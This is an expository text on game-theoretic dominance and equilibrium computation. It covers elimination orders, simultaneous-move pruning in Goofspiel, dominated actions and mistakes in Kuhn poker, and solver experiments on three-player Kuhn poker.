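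Different orders of deleting conditionally dominated strategies can leave different strategies, but Chen and Micali proved that the remaining sets can always be matched so that corresponding strategies lead to the same endpoints. Their theorem covers games with hidden information and simultaneous moves if the players have perfect recall, but not games with chance moves.

The proof replaces conditional dominance with a relation that is easier to handle. Under this relation, one strategy dominates another if at least one opposing strategy leads the two to different endpoints and the first gives a higher payoff against every such opposing strategy. Chen and Micali show that both relations allow the same orders of elimination. Suppose *s* dominates *d*, and the analyst then deletes every opposing strategy that leads the two to different endpoints. The analyst can no longer delete *d*, but keeping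 it adds no endpoints because it now always leads to the same endpoint as *s*. Different orders can therefore leave different strategies but the same endpoints.

In a tree with open moves and no ties, backward induction is one order of removing dominated strategies. It therefore reaches the same endpoint as testing whole strategies for dominance, in time linear in the size of the tree.

### Changing one decision at a time

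An analyst could also start with a complete plan and try to improve it one move at a time. A player with 30 decisions, each between two moves, has only 30 ways to change a single move. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) studies when this shortcut works. At each step, the player switches to a plan that weakly dominates the current one and differs from it at one information set, and stops when no such plan exists.

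Zhang proves that the process always ends at a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as every other strategy whatever the opponents do, if some plan meets two conditions at each information set it reaches. First, the plan's move must be at least as good as any alternative, whatever the opponents do and whatever the player does at other information sets. Second, for every choice of those other moves, the plan's move must be strictly better for at least one choice by the opponents. Conversely, if the process always ends at a dominant strategy, some plan meets these conditions, unless two dominant strategies choose different moves at an information set they both reach.

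The process can fail in a game with a single player. The player first goes left or right, then makes a second move, with a payoff of 10 or 0 after left and 5 or 0 after right. If the player plans to go right and choose 5, but would choose 0 after left, no single change to the plan raises the payoff. Changing the first move gives 0, changing the move after left makes no difference, and changing the move after right gives 0. Going left and choosing 10 would be better, but that requires two changes at once.

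Backward induction doesn't get stuck here because it solves the second moves first, so left already has a value of 10 when we compare it with right.

Chess has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose White can force a win, but its plan contains two losing moves, and correcting the first would lead to the position where the second occurs. Correcting only the first does not always improve the plan, because the original plan may still win after the first mistake if Black also makes a mistake. Correcting only the second changes nothing, since play does not reach it. Zhang concludes that White cannot always find a dominant strategy by changing one move at a time.

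### When both players move at once

In some games, such as the card game Goofspiel, the players see all earlier moves but choose their next moves at the same time. Each Goofspiel player holds one suit, and a third suit provides the prizes, which lie face up in a fixed order. In each turn both players play a card, and the higher card wins the next prize. If the cards are equal, nobody gets the prize. The player with the higher prize total wins.

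In a game tree with simultaneous moves, each position is a small matrix, and each cell leads to another position. The analyst can still use backward induction, but deleting dominated moves is no longer enough, because a position may resemble matching pennies, where no move is dominated. If the game is zero-sum, the analyst solves a linear program for each matrix instead of comparing moves, then writes the matrix's value into the cell that leads to it.

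Saffidine, Finnsson and Buro (2012), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning for Games with Simultaneous Moves*, use dominance to avoid searching parts of the tree. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every position. The bounds start at the lowest and highest payoffs in the game and become equal once the algorithm knows the value. The algorithm can delete a row if some mixture of the other rows, evaluated at their lower bounds, does at least as well in every column as that row does at its upper bounds.

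Take the matrix that introduced mixed dominators, now as one position in a zero-sum game, with the position after M and R still unexplored:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | ? |
| **B** | 1 | 5 |

If the rules limited both cells in row M to at most 3, the algorithm could delete M without searching either position, because a fair coin between T and B earns 3 against both columns. With the matrix as shown, the algorithm computes how low the missing value must be for M to be dominated. It uses a linear program to find the mixture of T and B that earns the most against R while earning at least 2 against L. This mixture plays T with probability 1/4 and earns 2 against L and 4 against R. So if the missing position is worth 4 or less, M can be deleted. The search of that position can stop as soon as it proves this upper bound, without finding the exact value.

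The linear program also includes a row for what the row player can already guarantee by choosing differently earlier in the game. A similar program for the columns gives an upper limit. If the value of the missing position reaches that limit, the search can delete the column.

### How this differs from alpha-beta pruning

Ordinary alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs use, is for games in which players take turns. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now examining another. If Black has a winning reply to the second move, the program can drop that move by comparing just two numbers, without looking at Black's other replies.

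With simultaneous moves, one bad cell does not rule out a row, because the opponent chooses a column without seeing the row, and the row may do well in other columns. To remove a row, the algorithm has to find a mixture of other rows that does at least as well in every column. If only one player has a choice, the linear program for finding this mixture reduces to the alpha-beta comparison, which drops a move when its upper bound is no higher than another move's lower bound.

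Alpha-beta pruning roughly doubles the depth that a program can search in the same time, and its comparisons cost almost nothing. The linear programs take much longer, as Saffidine and colleagues' results for Goofspiel show:

| Cards per suit | Positions, no pruning | Positions, full pruning | Time, no pruning | Time, full pruning | Best time, some bounds skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,926 | 516 | 0.19 s | 0.22 s | 0.17 s |
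| 6 | 58,173 | 13,560 | 5.6 s | 5.9 s | 5.0 s |
| 7 | 2,578,710 | 757,699 | 247 s | 324 s | 238 s |

With seven cards, full pruning avoids 71% of the positions but takes 31% longer, because it solves about 4.1 million linear programs instead of 2.6 million. The algorithm does better if it doesn't compute bounds until part of a matrix is filled in. In the best setting for seven cards, it searches 1.7 million positions and saves about 4% of the time. The best saving was about 11% with five and six cards but only 4% with seven, although Saffidine and colleagues thought that the savings in time were growing with the size of the game.

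Both methods were much faster than the sequence form, which took 152 seconds with five cards and needed more than 2 GB of memory with six. The other two never needed more than 60 MB. The sequence form puts the whole game into one linear program, while the other methods solve many small ones, which they can do because the players see all earlier moves.

### Searching for good moves instead of deleting bad ones

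Pruning by dominance can't skip an undominated move, even if no equilibrium uses it. This matrix of the row player's payoffs adapts an example from Saffidine and colleagues. The middle entry is 2 instead of 3, so that there is only one equilibrium:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **A2** | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **A3** | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The only equilibrium is A2 against B2, but no row or column is dominated, so the algorithm could not delete anything even with exact values for all nine cells.

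A later algorithm, from *Using Double-Oracle Method and Serialized Alpha-Beta Search for Pruning in Simultaneous Move*, adds moves to a small matrix instead of removing them from a full one. It starts with a few moves for each player, solves that matrix, and adds each player's best reply to the solution. It repeats this until neither player has a better reply outside the matrix. If it starts with A2 and B2 in the example above, it checks only the other cells in that row and column and never evaluates the four corners. From a poor start, it may need all nine cells.

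The algorithm also computes bounds with ordinary alpha-beta search by making the players move in turn. If the row player moves first at every position and the column player sees the move, the row player can do no better than with simultaneous moves, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. Reversing the order gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, they are the value of the position, and the algorithm doesn't need to solve any linear programs there.

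## Kuhn poker: from dominated strategies to dominated actions

In the games of the last section, the players see all earlier moves. In poker they also take turns but cannot see each other's cards, so a solver cannot treat each position separately. Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand, and researchers still use this game to test ideas about dominance.

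The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card that the other player cannot see. Player 1 either checks, which means passing without betting, or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose the chip already in the pot, or call by adding one more. After a check, player 2 can check or bet one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. The winner gains two chips after a call and one chip otherwise. There are six possible deals and five ways to play each one, so the tree has 30 endpoints.

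### Reducing the matrix by hand

With each card, player 1 can bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call, which makes 3^3 = 27 plans. Player 2 needs one answer to a check and one to a bet for each card, which makes 4^3 = 64 plans. The matrix therefore has 1,728 cells. An analyst can start with three deletions:

- Neither player calls with the jack. The jack never wins, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one.
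- Neither player folds the king to a bet. Calling wins two chips and folding loses one.
- Player 2 does not check the king after a check. Checking wins one chip, while betting wins one if player 1 folds and two if player 1 calls.

This leaves 12 plans for player 1 and 8 for player 2, and two more moves are now dominated:

- Player 2 does not bet the queen after a check. Player 1 now folds the jack and calls with the king, so the bet wins no more from the jack than a check would, and it loses two chips to the king instead of one.
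- Player 1 does not open with a bet on the queen. Checking and then calling loses no more to the king, and it wins two chips instead of one if player 2 bets with the jack.

Player 1 now has 8 plans and player 2 has 4, as in Kuhn's printed matrix. Kuhn's explanation leaves out the rule that player 2 bets the king after a check, without which player 2 would have 8 plans. The reduced matrix below shows player 1's total winnings over the six deals. In the row labels, the queen's move is the answer to a bet. In the column labels, the jack's move is the answer to a check and the queen's is the answer to a bet.

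| Player 1 | J checks, Q folds | J checks, Q calls | J bets, Q folds | J bets, Q calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **J checks, Q folds, K checks** | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **J checks, Q folds, K bets** | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| **J checks, Q calls, K checks** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **J checks, Q calls, K bets** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **J bets, Q folds, K checks** | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| **J bets, Q folds, K bets** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
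| **J bets, Q calls, K checks** | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| **J bets, Q calls, K bets** | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

These deletions all rely on weak dominance. For example, a plan that calls with the jack does as well as one that folds if the opponent never bets. Removing weakly dominated strategies can lose equilibria, so Kuhn checked whether any were lost here. Against player 2's equilibrium strategies, calling with the jack costs player 1 an extra chip whenever player 2 has the king, so no equilibrium strategy calls with the jack. Similar arguments cover the other deletions, so the reduced matrix keeps every equilibrium.

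The players have five decisions left. Player 1 chooses how often to bet the jack, bet the king and call with the queen. Player 2 chooses how often to bet the jack after a check and call with the queen. If player 2 calls with the queen one third of the time, player 1's jack loses one chip on average whether player 1 bets it or checks. If player 2 also bets the jack one third of the time, player 1 does equally well with either option in the other two decisions. These are player 2's only equilibrium probabilities. Player 1 may bet the king with any probability *γ*, but must then bet the jack with probability *γ*/3 and call with the queen with probability (1 + *γ*)/3. In equilibrium, player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

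The same deletions work for any ante and any bet, because they depend only on which payoff is larger. But the equilibrium depends on the amounts, so the analyst still has to calculate how often to bluff. For a bet of twice the ante, Kuhn found an equilibrium in which player 1 never opens with a bet, player 2 bets only with the king, and the game is even.

### Deleting a plan can leave every move in place

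In Kuhn poker, each deletion removes a move at an information set, such as calling with the jack, but deleting one plan from the matrix usually removes no move from the tree. In the two-type game from the section on private types, for example, the analyst could delete the plan "always *a*" but could not delete *a* for either type.

That deletion does rule out some behaviour. Let *p* be the probability that type 1 plays *a* and *q* the probability that type 2 does. The three remaining plans can produce any *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* ≤ 1. Deleting the plan makes a program that works with these probabilities slightly larger, because it adds a constraint and removes no variable.

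*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a tree without chance moves that has the same property. Player 1 chooses *a* or *b*, and later *e* or *f*. Playing *b* and then *e* always gives Player 1 exactly 1 less than playing *a* and then *e*, but no move in the tree is dominated.

### The sequence form

A sequence is a list of the moves that one player makes on the way to some point in the tree. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has four sequences for each of the three cards: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. The empty sequence, which stands for the start of the game, brings the total to 13. Player 2 also has 13, because for each card there are two possible answers to a check and two to a bet.

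A strategy gives each sequence a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The empty sequence has weight 1. At every information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it add up to the weight of the sequence that leads to it. With *w* for player 1's weights, the equations for the queen are:

*w*(check) + *w*(bet) = 1

*w*(check, fold) + *w*(check, call) = *w*(check)

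Each player has six information sets, so with the equation for the empty sequence there are seven equations per player.

Using weights instead of action probabilities keeps the program linear. The chance that player 1 checks the queen and then calls is a single weight, whereas expressing it with action probabilities requires multiplying two variables, which a linear program does not allow. Each endpoint corresponds to one sequence of player 1 and one of player 2, so the payoffs fit in a 13 by 13 matrix. Only 30 entries are non-zero, each equal to the payoff at an endpoint multiplied by 1/6, the probability of the deal.

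To find player 1's equilibrium strategy, the linear program adds one number for each of player 2's six information sets and maximises their sum. Each number may be no higher than what player 1 gets from either of player 2's moves there. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the number *v* has to satisfy:

*v* ≤ (*w*(bet J) + *w*(bet K))/6, if player 2 folds

*v* ≤ (2*w*(bet K) − 2*w*(bet J))/6, if player 2 calls

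If player 1 always bets the king and bets the jack one third of the time, both limits are 2/9, so player 2 gains nothing by choosing one move over the other.

Deleting a move from the tree removes its sequence and every sequence that continues it. The deletions in Kuhn poker remove three of player 1's sequences and four of player 2's, which leaves a 10 by 9 matrix with 16 endpoints. In the two-type game, deleting "always *a*" removes no sequences. An analyst who wants a smaller program therefore needs a test for single moves.

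### Definitions that fail

Dominated actions are surprisingly hard to define, and Ganzfried considers several definitions before settling on one.

Under the simplest definition, action *b* dominates action *a* at the same information set if every endpoint after *b* has a higher payoff for the player than every endpoint after *a*. The weak version allows ties, as long as some endpoint after *b* has a higher payoff. Ganzfried calls this strong dominance. It is easy to test by reading the payoffs after each action, and it is enough to delete calls with the jack and folds with the king.

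It misses many bad moves, however, because it compares endpoints from different deals. For example, suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 checks. Betting can win a chip from a jack and checking can lose a chip to a king, so not every endpoint after player 2 checks is better than every endpoint after player 2 bets. But player 2's choice doesn't affect which card player 1 holds, and checking is at least as good as betting against either card.

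Chance can also make a move clearly bad without making it worse at every endpoint. In Ganzfried's example, a fair coin toss is followed by player 1's choice between two actions. Player 1 does not see the result of the toss, but player 2 sees it and player 1's choice, and then moves. After the analyst deletes player 2's dominated moves, the payoffs to player 1 are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
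| **Action 1** | −100 | 100 |
| **Action 2** | −50 | −50 |

Action 1 yields 0 on average and action 2 yields −50. Player 1 should never choose action 2, but it is not removed under strong dominance because action 1 can yield −100, which is worse than −50.

Comparing whole strategies by their expected payoffs solves this problem. Action *a* is then strictly dominated if some strategy that never plays *a* does better than every strategy that always plays it, whatever the opponents do. But the opponents may prevent play from reaching the information set. In the threat game, l and r tie if player 1 stops the game, so l would not be strictly dominated.

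An earlier version of Ganzfried's paper therefore compared only strategies that lead to the information set, against opponents who do not prevent it. This definition is still too demanding, because the strategies can also differ in parts of the tree unrelated to the action. Suppose a player holds card X or card Y with equal probability. With X, action *a* pays 0 and action *b* pays 1. With Y, the player guesses which of two moves the opponent has secretly made, and a correct guess pays 10. The player should never choose *a*, since *b* pays more with X. But a strategy that plays *a* and guesses correctly gets 5 on average, and no strategy that plays *b* can guess correctly against both of the opponent's moves, so *a* would not be dominated under this definition.

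### Changing one action and nothing else

The current version of the paper compares actions while holding the rest of the player's strategy fixed. Action *a* is strictly dominated at an information set if some lottery over the other actions there gives a higher expected payoff than *a*, whatever the player does elsewhere and whatever the opponents do, provided that play can reach the set. It is weakly dominated if some lottery over those actions never gives a lower expected payoff than *a* and sometimes gives a higher one.

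This handles all the examples above. In the coin game, action 1 yields 50 more than action 2 on average. In the threat game, r yields more than l whenever player 2 gets to move. With card X, *b* yields 1 more than *a*, whatever the player would guess with card Y.

The proof that deletion is safe resembles the one for matrices. Suppose the analyst deletes a dominated action *a* and finds an equilibrium of the smaller tree. Let σ be the strategy of the player whose action was deleted, and τ the strategies of the others. The smaller tree may lack some information sets that follow *a*, so the analyst first adds arbitrary moves at those sets.

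Now consider any strategy σ′ of this player that uses *a*. Let σ″ be the same strategy with the probability of *a* moved to the lottery that dominates it. With *u* for the player's expected payoff,

*u*(σ′, τ) ≤ *u*(σ″, τ) ≤ *u*(σ, τ).

The first inequality holds because the lottery dominates *a*, whatever moves the analyst added for the opponents. The second holds because σ″ was available in the smaller tree, where σ was a best reply. The player therefore cannot gain by using *a*. The opponents cannot gain by changing the added moves, since σ never plays *a*, so play never reaches them. Their other options are the same as before. So the equilibrium of the smaller tree is also an equilibrium of the full tree, and the analyst can repeat the argument for each deletion.

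The proof also shows why the opponents' play after *a* can be left unspecified. A solver that deletes *a* never has to compute their responses to it, so deleting an action near the start of the game saves much more computation than deleting one near the end.

### Player 1's queen

The choice of definition affects one of the deletions in Kuhn poker. After the other deletions, suppose player 1 holds the queen and player 2 bets a jack after a check with probability *b*. Player 2 is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, so player 1's average payoffs are:

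| Player 1's plan with the queen | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Bet | −1/2 |
| Check, then call | −1/2 + *b*/2 |
| Check, then fold | −*b* |

With the queen, checking and then calling is never worse than betting, and it is better if player 2 ever bets with the jack. The analyst can therefore delete the bet from the matrix, where each plan includes both decisions. But checking and then folding is worse than betting when player 2 bets with the jack more than half the time (*b* > 1/2). If player 1's later play is fixed as folding, switching from betting to checking can lower the payoff, so the bet is not even weakly dominated under Ganzfried's current definition. Keeping the bet leaves player 1 with 12 plans instead of 8, and the game with 18 endpoints instead of 16.

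Under Gibson's definition, this bet is strictly dominated because later play can change along with the action. Checking and then calling two thirds of the time gives player 1 an average payoff of −1/3 for any value of *b*, which is better than the −1/2 from betting. Deleting the bet is also safe, because the safety proof still works if the analyst replaces the action together with the moves that follow it. Fewer actions can be deleted under Ganzfried's narrower definition, but those deletions are no safer.

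The two definitions can disagree only where a player may have to move again. In Kuhn poker, this applies only to player 1's three opening decisions, one for each card. At the other nine information sets, the player is making their last move, so there is no later play to change. These nine are also the sets for which Ganzfried gives a polynomial-time test using linear programs.

### What Gambit deleted

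For years, the Gambit software package included a tool that deleted dominated actions from game trees. *Investigating dominated strategies and actions*, an older page of its manual, describes a strictly dominated action as one that is always worse than another, regardless of the player's beliefs, which are the probabilities the player assigns to the positions in the information set.

In Ganzfried's coin game, the tool deleted player 2's dominated moves but not player 1's action 2. Ganzfried found no documentation of the algorithm, but the manual's description would explain the result. Player 1 would prefer action 2 if they believed that the coin had landed heads with probability above 3/4. A player who knows that the coin is fair could not believe this, but a test that allows any belief has to keep the action.

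Gambit's developers removed this tool from the graphical interface in version 16.5.0 (January 2026) because it used "a non-standard formulation of dominance", according to the changelog on Gambit's *Install* page. The current manual page, *Investigating dominated strategies*, covers only strategies in payoff tables. Gambit users who want to shrink a tree by deleting dominated actions now have to find those actions by other means.

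### Playing without dominated actions

Avoiding dominated actions is enough to play Kuhn poker fairly well. Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, discusses a tournament that Gibson ran between six strategies. One chose every action at random with equal probabilities. Another avoided the actions that are dominated at the start, and a third also avoided betting with the queen. Both were otherwise random. The remaining three were equilibrium strategies that bet the king with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. The scores are in thousandths of a chip per hand, averaged over both seats:

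| Strategy | Against the random player | Against the three equilibria | Against all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | −111, −138, −166 | −174 |
| No actions dominated at the start | 270 | −55, −34, −13 | 27 |
| No iteratively dominated actions | 187 | 0, 0, 0 | 43 |
| Equilibrium | 111 to 166 | 0 | 33 to 36 |

In Gibson's figures, the strategy that avoids all iteratively dominated actions tied against all three equilibrium strategies and had the highest total, because it won more from the random player. The 2019 paper instead summarises the result as a win for the equilibrium strategies, with that strategy behind them.

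The ties occur because every row of the reduced matrix is part of some equilibrium strategy. Each row, and therefore any mixture of rows, earns player 1 exactly −1/18 against player 2's equilibrium strategy. The columns have the same property, so an equilibrium strategy, averaged over both seats, breaks even against a player who uses only undominated actions.

An opponent who adapts to the strategy without iteratively dominated actions would do better. That strategy bets the jack half the time and calls with the queen half the time, while player 2's equilibrium strategy does each one third of the time. By always calling with the queen and, as player 1, never betting the jack, this opponent would win an average of 1/12 of a chip (83 thousandths) per hand. Removing dominated actions prevents obvious errors but doesn't stop a player from bluffing too often.

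### Mistakes that nothing dominates

In the three-card game, the five deletions that Kuhn made by hand remove exactly the moves that no equilibrium uses. This is a coincidence of the small deck. Ganzfried's 2019 paper calls an action a mistake if no equilibrium ever plays it, and counts mistakes and dominated actions in Kuhn poker with larger decks. Each player has four actions per card, and each pair of numbers below gives player 1's count and then player 2's:

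| Cards in the deck | Actions per player | Dominated | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2, 3 | 5, 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 2, 3 | 11, 14 |
| 20 | 80 | 2, 3 | 21, 31 |
| 50 | 200 | 2, 3 | 49, 64 |
| 100 | 400 | 2, 3 | 93, 93 |

With four or more cards, the only dominated actions are calling with the lowest card, folding the highest card to a bet and, for player 2, checking the highest card after a check. With 100 cards, 5 of the 800 actions are dominated, while 186 are mistakes.

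The paper defines dominated actions by strong dominance. This is stricter than necessary, but broader definitions would not delete any more actions here, because every remaining action is the only best choice against some strategy that the opponent could still play. For example, calling with the second-lowest card is right if the opponent bets only with the lowest. In the three-card game, betting the queen could be ruled out because the opponent had only one sensible reply with each of the other cards. A larger deck adds middle cards, with which an opponent may reasonably fold or call.

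Random zero-sum matrix games show a similar gap between mistakes and dominated strategies. With 50 strategies per player, an average of 24.85 of a player's strategies were mistakes and none were dominated. In 3 by 3 games the difference was small, with an average of 1.20 mistakes and 0.94 iteratively dominated strategies.

Finding mistakes requires solving the game first. For a two-player zero-sum game, one linear program finds the value of the game. A second then finds the maximum weight an action can have among strategies that guarantee that value. If the maximum is 0, the action is a mistake. With the sequence form, both programs are about as large as the game tree, so the test takes polynomial time. Ganzfried suggests using mistakes to evaluate how people play, for example to detect online poker players who secretly use a solver.

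Weakly dominated strategies need not be mistakes, even in zero-sum games. Ganzfried adds a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors for both players. It gives player 1 the same payoff as rock against the three usual moves and 1 less against the opponent's fourth option, so rock weakly dominates it. Player 1 can still guarantee the value of the game, 0, by playing paper, scissors and the fourth option with equal probability.

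Even if someone supplied a list of mistakes for free, a solver could not safely delete them. As with the criterion between dominance and equilibrium, a deletion can create new equilibria, and this happens in zero-sum games too. Here are the row player's payoffs in one:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | −1 | 1 |

The row player can guarantee 0 only by always playing U, so D is a mistake. If D is removed, U against R is an equilibrium, but in the original game the row player would switch to D against R.

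## Three-player Kuhn poker: what deletion does for a solver

The linear program for the whole game of two-player Kuhn poker is too small to show how much deletion helps a solver. With a third player, linear programming no longer finds an equilibrium, and exact methods can take exponential time. One exact method found an equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker within seconds after deletion, but had not found one after 24 hours without it.

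The rules are the same as in the two-player game, but the deck also has an ace, which is the highest card. Once someone bets, the other two players fold or call in turn, and the highest card among those who have not folded wins the pot.

There are 24 deals and 13 possible betting sequences for each, which gives 312 endpoints. A player can act in four situations: before anyone has bet, after a bet with the other opponent still to answer, after a bet and a fold, and after a bet and a call. With four possible cards, that makes 16 information sets per player.

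### The dominated actions

Four kinds of action are dominated in this game:

- **Calling a bet with the jack.** As in the two-player game, the jack cannot win, so calling only adds to the loss.
- **Folding the ace to a bet.** Folding loses one chip. Calling wins at least three, the bet and the other two antes.
- **Calling with the queen after a bet and a call.** Only the jack is lower than the queen, so at least one of the two opponents in the showdown has the king or the ace. Calling loses two chips and folding loses one.
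- **Checking the ace as player 3 after two checks.** Checking wins the other two antes. Betting wins them too, plus a chip from each opponent who calls.

Checking with the ace is only weakly dominated, because betting earns no more if both opponents fold. The other actions are strictly dominated. Calling a single bet with the queen is not dominated, since the bettor may be bluffing with the jack.

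The rules for the jack and the ace facing a bet each apply to three players in three situations, which makes 18 deletions. The queen adds three more and player 3's check adds one, for a total of 22.

Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, proved that every equilibrium avoids 21 of these actions wherever play reaches the decision. Their proof does not cover the check with the ace, but no equilibrium in the family they found uses it. Setting the 21 corresponding probabilities to 0 or 1 left 27 of the 48 probabilities unknown. It also made the algebra manageable by shortening the formulas for the three players' expected payoffs from 333, 457 and 457 terms to 134, 158 and 167.

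Ganzfried took the list of deletions from this earlier analysis rather than from an automatic test, since the linear programs for dominated actions work only for two-player games. But the test for strong dominance, which simply compares endpoints, works with any number of players and would find all 22. For example, a player holding the queen who faces a bet and a call gets −2 at every endpoint if she calls and −1 if she folds.

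The deletions have these effects on the tree:

| | Full game | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 601 | 415 |
| Endpoints | 312 | 162 |
| Positions where a player moves | 288 | 252 |
| Information sets | 48 | 48 |
| Information sets with a choice | 48 | 26 |

All 48 information sets remain because each deletion leaves one move in place, but at 22 of them the player no longer has a choice.

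### Equilibrium as a quadratic program

A solver can still use the sequence form with three players. The unknowns are the weights of each player's sequences and two kinds of auxiliary variable. Each information set has a value, which is the most the player can earn from there on against the other players' strategies, multiplied by the probability that the deal and their moves lead there. Each sequence has a slack, the amount by which its last move falls short of that value. The strategies form an equilibrium if, for every sequence,

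weight × slack = 0,

so that players use only moves that cost them nothing.

A linear program does not allow such products. The payoffs also contain products, because what a player earns from a move depends on both opponents, and the probability of reaching an endpoint includes the product of their weights. The full game has 396 different products of two players' weights.

In 2025 Ganzfried gave these conditions to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. Solvers of this kind typically replace each product with linear inequalities that enclose it, as *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation* (2025) explains. Suppose *w* stands for the product of two weights *y* and *z*, each between 0 and 1. The inequalities are

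*w* ≥ 0, *w* ≥ *y* + *z* − 1, *w* ≤ *y* and *w* ≤ *z*.

When *y* and *z* are both 1/2, their product is 1/4, but these inequalities allow any *w* from 0 to 1/2. The solver therefore splits the range of a variable in two and bounds the product more tightly in each part. Halving the ranges of both *y* and *z* reduces the largest possible error to a quarter of its previous size. The solver discards any part in which the inequalities have no solution. This method is called branch and bound.

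Each product adds an error that the solver must remove, and the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of variables it has to split. Deleting an action fixes its weight at 0, so every product containing that weight disappears. Where only one move remains, its weight equals the weight of the sequence before it, so one variable replaces two. After Gurobi's own simplifications, the full game had 396 products and the reduced game had 201.

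Ganzfried fixed 22 weights at 0 and kept all the conditions for the full game, rather than cutting branches off the tree. The conditions still require that no deleted move would be an improvement, so any solution is an equilibrium of the full game. This would be true even if the analyst fixed the weights of undominated actions at 0, whereas deleting an undominated strategy from a matrix can produce a false equilibrium. Dominance guarantees that a solution exists, and without it the search might have none.

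### Run times with and without deletion

Gurobi solved the reduced game in 2.47 seconds. No player could gain more than 1.4 × 10^−17 chips by deviating from the solution, so it is an exact equilibrium for practical purposes. On the full game, the same program found no solution in 24 hours.

Deletion helped Gambit's logit method much less. This method starts from players who often make errors and follows their behaviour as the errors become rarer, until it is close to an equilibrium. It took 43 seconds on the reduced game, or 49 seconds from the command line. The command-line version took 2 minutes 34 seconds on the full game, so deletion made it about three times as fast. In its solution of the reduced game, no player could gain more than about 0.00002 chips by changing strategy alone. None of Gambit's other methods solved even the reduced game. Some work only for two players, and the rest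 crashed or found nothing within ten minutes.

The difference is likely because the logit method's work at each step depends on the size of the tree, and deletion removes about half the endpoints. Branch and bound may have to split the ranges of many variables in combination, so removing some of them can save far more work.

The two methods found different equilibria. In the family described by Szafron and colleagues, player 2 always loses 1/48 of a chip per hand on average. But player 2 can shift money from player 1 to player 3, while staying in equilibrium, by betting the jack or the queen more often after a check, so player 1's average loss ranges from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip. Player 1 loses about 0.021 chips in Gurobi's solution, which is the minimum, and 0.028 in the logit method's. Deletion rules out none of these equilibria, because none of them uses any of the 22 deleted actions.

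### Solving the full game without deletion

In June 2026 Ganzfried published a version of the program that solves the full game with no action deleted. It took 1.1 seconds (Ganzfried, 2026, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*).

The only change was to limit the auxiliary variables. The original program allowed slacks of any size and any value at an information set. To enclose a product of two variables well, the solver needs a finite range for both, and the inequalities it uses are nearly useless if a slack has no upper limit.

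Ganzfried's *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) derives bounds on the values and slacks from the payoffs. A player can lose at most 2 chips and win at most 4, so a slack, the amount by which one move falls short of another, is at most 6. The uniform bound on the values is 170, which allows 10 (the largest payoff plus the largest slack) for each of a player's 16 information sets and for the start of the game. A tighter bound counts only the information set itself and the player's later ones. It is 40 for player 1's opening decisions, each followed by three more of that player's information sets, and 10 for player 3, who acts only once per hand. The slacks also have tighter bounds, calculated separately for each sequence.

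The November 2026 revision of the paper compares all the combinations on the full game. The table shows the solving time in seconds:

| | No limit on values | Uniform limit on values | Finer limits on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No limit on slacks** | nothing in 300 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| **Uniform limit on slacks** | 1.85 | 16.27 | 2.62 |
| **Finer limits on slacks** | 13.47 | 3.32 | 10.70 |

Gurobi found an equilibrium in under 17 seconds for each of the eight programs with limits, but found none in 300 seconds for the program without limits. After simplification, the program without limits contained 492 products. With either uniform limit alone, the program contained 396 products and 96 yes-or-no variables. The drop of 96 products matches the number of moves in the game, which suggests that Gurobi replaced each product of a weight and a slack with a yes-or-no choice of which one is 0.

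Solving the reduced game without limits took 9.74 seconds in the same series of experiments. Five of the eight programs with limits solved the full game faster, and the fastest took about a fifteenth of the time. So on this game, the limits sped up the solver at least as much as deletion did.

None of these runs combines deletion with limits, so they do not test whether deletion still helps once the limits are in place. Deletion removes variables, which should help. But fixing a weight at 0 also limits a variable, and adding limits can slow the solver down. The program took 0.64 or 1.85 seconds with either uniform limit alone, and 16.27 seconds with both.

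### How much one small game can show

The running time depends heavily on where the solver searches first, because it can stop as soon as it finds an equilibrium. With only the uniform limit on values, it finished without splitting any range, but with both uniform limits it examined 7,886 parts. Each running time in the table comes from a single run with one random seed. Ganzfried repeated some runs with the same seed and got the same search, so the repetitions do not show how much the time would vary with another seed.

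The reduced game without limits took 2.47 seconds in the earlier experiment and 9.74 seconds in the later one. Both experiments used the same type of processor but different software, and Ganzfried warns that the comparison is not controlled. A difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence, even when one takes 25 times as long as the other.

The difference between 2.47 seconds and 24 hours is much larger, and the program without limits also failed on the full game in the later experiment. Deletion probably determined whether that program could solve the game. But a few limits could repair the program's weakness, so the result is better evidence of that weakness than of the full game's difficulty. All these runs used Gurobi, whose code is not public. Deletion and limits might affect another solver differently.

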